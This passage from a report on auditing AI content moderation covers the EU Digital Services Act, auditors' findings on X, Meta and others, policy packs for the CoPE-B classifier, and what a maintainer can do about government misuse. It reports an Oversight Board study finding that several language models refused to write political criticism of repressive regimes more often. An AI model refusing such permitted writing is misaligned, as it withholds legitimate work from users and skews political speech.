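The same proofs could also strengthen censorship. Chinese law requires smaller platforms to police their own users, but their staff can quietly leave some posts up. A government could order every platform to prove that each post had passed through an approved classifier under an approved policy. It would then know which platforms were not complying, without sending an inspector.

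## Audits and oversight of operators and maintainers

A network can prove that CoPE-B applied a certain policy to a post, but people still have to judge whether the policy is fair. Suppose the network in the earlier example deletes the post calling old people parasites and suspends its author for a year. The author might object that the rule suppresses an opinion about voting rights, that a year is too long for one insult, and that the reviewer who rejected the appeal spent four seconds on it. Cryptographic records could confirm all the facts, including the review time, but not whether the policy is legitimate, the penalty proportionate or the appeal genuine.

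If a network reverses only 2% of contested removals on appeal, its classifier may be very accurate, or its reviewers may be upholding removals by default. An auditor can tell which by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of rejected appeals.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms, and to give users reasons for removing their posts. Platforms must also publish error rates for automated moderation and have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints. Small companies are exempt from several of these duties.

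Services that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month face stricter rules, including a yearly independent audit. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the group in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must also break down their error rates by official EU language, and Arabic is not one of those languages.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards: the fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

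The DSA also gives researchers access to a platform's public data and lets national regulators approve some researchers for access to internal data. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for internal data in 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Approved researchers could, for example, request classifier scores and reviewers' decisions.

None of this applies to a ministry that runs CoPE-B on posts it has collected, because the ministry isn't an online platform. A volunteer forum has no audit duty either.

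### What auditors have examined

The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024, and every service except Wikipedia received some criticism. The table shows findings relevant to moderation from Zornetta's review and Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

| Service | Auditor | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| X | FTI Consulting | Its report left out error rates and safeguards for automated systems |
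| Zalando | Deloitte | Its published figures differed from its internal data |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | It had no inventory of the systems behind its figures, so Deloitte reached no conclusion |
| Facebook | EY | No conclusion on its terms, its reasons for removals or parts of its appeals system |

EY reached no conclusion on those parts of Facebook because the Commission was already investigating them and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding a conclusion on these grounds and argues that audits are especially relevant where a regulator suspects a breach.

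Even when auditors reached a conclusion, they relied heavily on the platform's own documents and definitions. EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to interpret the law, so Meta defined terms such as "frequently". Under Meta's definition, users who frequently post illegal content are first penalised at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient, but EY took no position on whether it was proportionate. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of algorithmic systems. Holznagel is mainly concerned with recommendation algorithms, but the auditors' disclaimers also cover moderation classifiers.

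FTI was stricter with X, giving negative conclusions even on duties under investigation. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave positive conclusions, some with comments, on 51 of 75 requirements. BDO gave no opinion on 10 because the Commission was investigating them, which made its overall opinion formally negative.

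For the other 14 duties, X reported no relevant cases in ten months, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. One is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if X had no such users, but X, like Meta, sets its own benchmarks. BDO also did not test how researcher access worked in practice. FTI had accepted X's access arrangements a year earlier, although the Commission had provisionally found them in breach.

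Users' experience can reveal problems that these audits miss. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), from a German group that supports targets of online abuse, describes complaint systems that gave incomplete feedback and no reference numbers, and some outside dispute bodies that took months to respond. HateAid also suspects, based on uniform processing times, that TikTok and X automate many decisions without labelling them. The evidence is indirect, but an auditor with the decision logs could fairly easily check whether the suspicion is correct.

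*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) proposes testing what a platform does as well as reading its documents. Auditors would run simulated user accounts and analyse how the platform's algorithms respond. The paper cites a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues studied recommendations and advertising, but auditors could test moderation similarly by submitting permitted posts, recording which ones disappear and appealing against every mistake.

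More recent reports suggest some progress. KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, finds that audit results are steadily improving but that moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), platforms published their first transparency reports in a common format in early 2026, which should make the reports easier to compare.

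Auditors can also reject a client's justification for its practices. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe how the auditor FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but nobody can calculate the recall without the total number of AI-generated videos.

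### Recommendations from EFF and the Oversight Board

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, make eight recommendations on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. They say companies should use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. Humans should decide appeals promptly, and users should be able to add context. Companies should also publish assessments of their effect on human rights and hold outside suppliers to the same principles. The last two recommendations are for lawmakers, who should not require automated moderation, even indirectly, or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

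EFF cites leaked Meta documents to show why language matters. According to the documents, the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means 77% of the deletions were mistakes, because a filter that deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have made the service unusable. An audit should give both rates, since they describe very different problems.

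Human review of appeals takes a substantial but manageable amount of staff time. If authors contest 1,000 removals a day and a careful review takes five minutes, the network in the example needs 83 hours a day, or about ten eight-hour shifts. The advice on suppliers is harder to apply to open models, because a forum that downloads CoPE-B can only test the model, while a platform that uses a hosted service can write audit rights into its contract.

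The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, makes binding decisions on individual posts. In June 2026 it made its first ruling on permanent account bans and called for a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

Meta announced in March that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw potential benefits but asked for regular audits of actual performance, published test results and independent oversight. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study of the subject in October, with a public request for advice on how to test and audit such systems. The study will draw on confidential early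 access to Meta's system, so outsiders may be unable to check some of the Board's conclusions.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused to write political criticism more than twice as often when it concerned repressive regimes. The study did not test how models classify posts, but a model that avoids criticising a government might also flag other people's criticism of it too readily. An auditor could check this with matched posts about different governments.

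Some unfairness arises outside the classifier. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that combats online antisemitism, told the Board that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. CoPE-B receives only a policy and a post, so an auditor looking for such favouritism would have to examine what the platform does after the classifier flags a post.

### Who approves a change

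A maintainer's mistake can affect many operators at once. Zentropi decides what goes into the next version of CoPE, but shared policies involve more people. ROOST hosts "policy packs", which are policies that community members contribute for a particular harm or model. OpenAI supplied a set for protecting teenagers. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, supplied a policy on terrorist and violent extremist content.

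Outsiders can inspect the policies and propose edits through a public GitHub repository. Someone who controls the repository must accept or reject each edit, but ROOST's announcement of CoPE-B does not cover who does this or on what grounds. ROOST invites packs that reflect contributors' own languages and norms, and warns operators to check that a pack suits their setup.

Suppose someone simplifies a policy on harmful body ideals by deleting its exception for posts about recovering from an eating disorder. If 80 forums with 10,000 posts a day each install the new version without reading it, and it wrongly flags 1 post in 1,000, they will wrongly flag 800 posts a day in total. Each forum would have only 10, which could easily pass for ordinary errors.

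Before approving the edit, a reviewer should run the old and new versions on the same test posts and publish every label that changed. Someone who knows the affected group should look at those changes, and the old version should stay available for operators who prefer it.

### Whether operators will edit a default policy

Policy packs could also leave many platforms with the same rules, which is close to Thickstun's worry about one company's standards. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* makes a similar argument about base models. Most platforms fine-tune an existing model instead of building their own, so a developer's training choices spread to the platforms that build on its model.

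OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents the teen policies as a starting point and strongly encourages developers to adapt them. In the same announcement, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media group that advised on the policies, hopes they will set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". But operators who can edit the policies can also weaken them, which would undermine a common minimum standard.

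Many of the intended users also lack the skills to edit a policy. OpenAI observes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and most small platforms have no library of tested policies. The reply is therefore convincing for a large network but fairly weak for a volunteer forum. Still, the forum's alternative may be a vague ban on "offensive" posts, which leaves even more to the model's training.

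Shared rules also do more harm in some areas than others. Few forums need their own definition of a dangerous challenge for teenagers, but governments disagree about which groups are terrorists. Dozens of platforms using the same extremism policy could end up taking one side of that dispute without their moderators ever discussing it. ROOST could find out how serious the problem is by asking operators which parts of a pack they changed.

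### Evaluation without an agreed standard

ROOST reports that practitioners often complain about the lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that the problem is harder when operators bring their own policies. Unlike a financial auditor, who can check accounts against published accounting rules, an auditor checking whether CoPE-B applies a forum's harassment rule well enough has no agreed set of test posts or pass mark. Solarova and colleagues point out that the DSA doesn't set a specific threshold for evidence either.

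An auditor can build a test from the operator's own posts, but wrong flags are much easier to measure this way than missed violations. On the network with 1,000,000 posts a day, the classifier flags 10,890 posts, and about 8% of those flags are correct. A random sample of 400 flagged posts would measure this precision to within about 3 percentage points. The classifier also misses 100 violations among the 989,110 posts it doesn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 of those posts would contain only about one violation, which is too few to reliably estimate how many the classifier misses.

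Someone also has to decide which of the sampled posts break the rule. If only the platform's staff decide, the audit tests the classifier against the company's own interpretation, much as EY did with Meta's definitions. A better audit would also have an outside panel judge the 400 flagged posts using only the published policy. If the staff found 33 violations among them and the panel found only 15, the company would probably be enforcing a stricter rule than the one it published.

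### When a government agency misuses the model

Suppose a journalist shows Zentropi good evidence that a government agency is using the text version of CoPE-B to remove opposition posts. The agency replies that it is enforcing a legal ban on campaigning before an election. Zentropi has to judge the policy for itself. The agency's explanation is hardly credible if it has been removing only opposition posts for eight months and allows no appeals.

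Zentropi still has several options, with different costs.

| Step | Effect on the agency | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the findings | Possible pressure from courts, journalists and other governments | May expose the journalist's source |
| Refuse support | The agency has to solve its own technical problems | Staff may turn away innocent users from the same country |
| Close hosted and gated access | The agency loses these services, if it used them | Small, if Zentropi has identified the right customer |
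| Restrict later releases | The agency may miss improvements | Forums face the same restrictions |

Publishing the findings is probably the most useful step, because people whose posts disappeared would learn that a classifier was involved and could use the findings to challenge the removals. Before publishing, Zentropi should have outside experts check the evidence and should agree with the journalist on what to leave out.

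Refusing support would achieve little. The model's documentation is public, and the agency's staff could ask questions in ROOST's community under another name.

A maintainer can restrict later releases without closing the whole model. The CoPE team tested its first version only in US English. If Zentropi had planned to add the country's language, it could offer the version with that language only as a hosted service, where it can see the policies that customers submit. Forums in that language would have to send their members' posts to Zentropi to use it, and the agency could keep using the version it already has.

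Zentropi can't recall the agency's copy or withdraw the Apache licence, and removing the model from Hugging Face would only stop new downloads from that page. It also can't find out how many other agencies are doing the same thing, or make this one restore the posts.

A maintainer would handle such a case better if it had decided before release who investigates reports of misuse, who outside the company reviews the evidence, and when it publishes the result. Otherwise, a small company may have to decide this after a journalist calls, possibly with a government contract at stake. ROOST could offer a common procedure and an independent panel for the models in its community, which would spare small maintainers some of the work and leave the decision to people who would not lose sales because of it.
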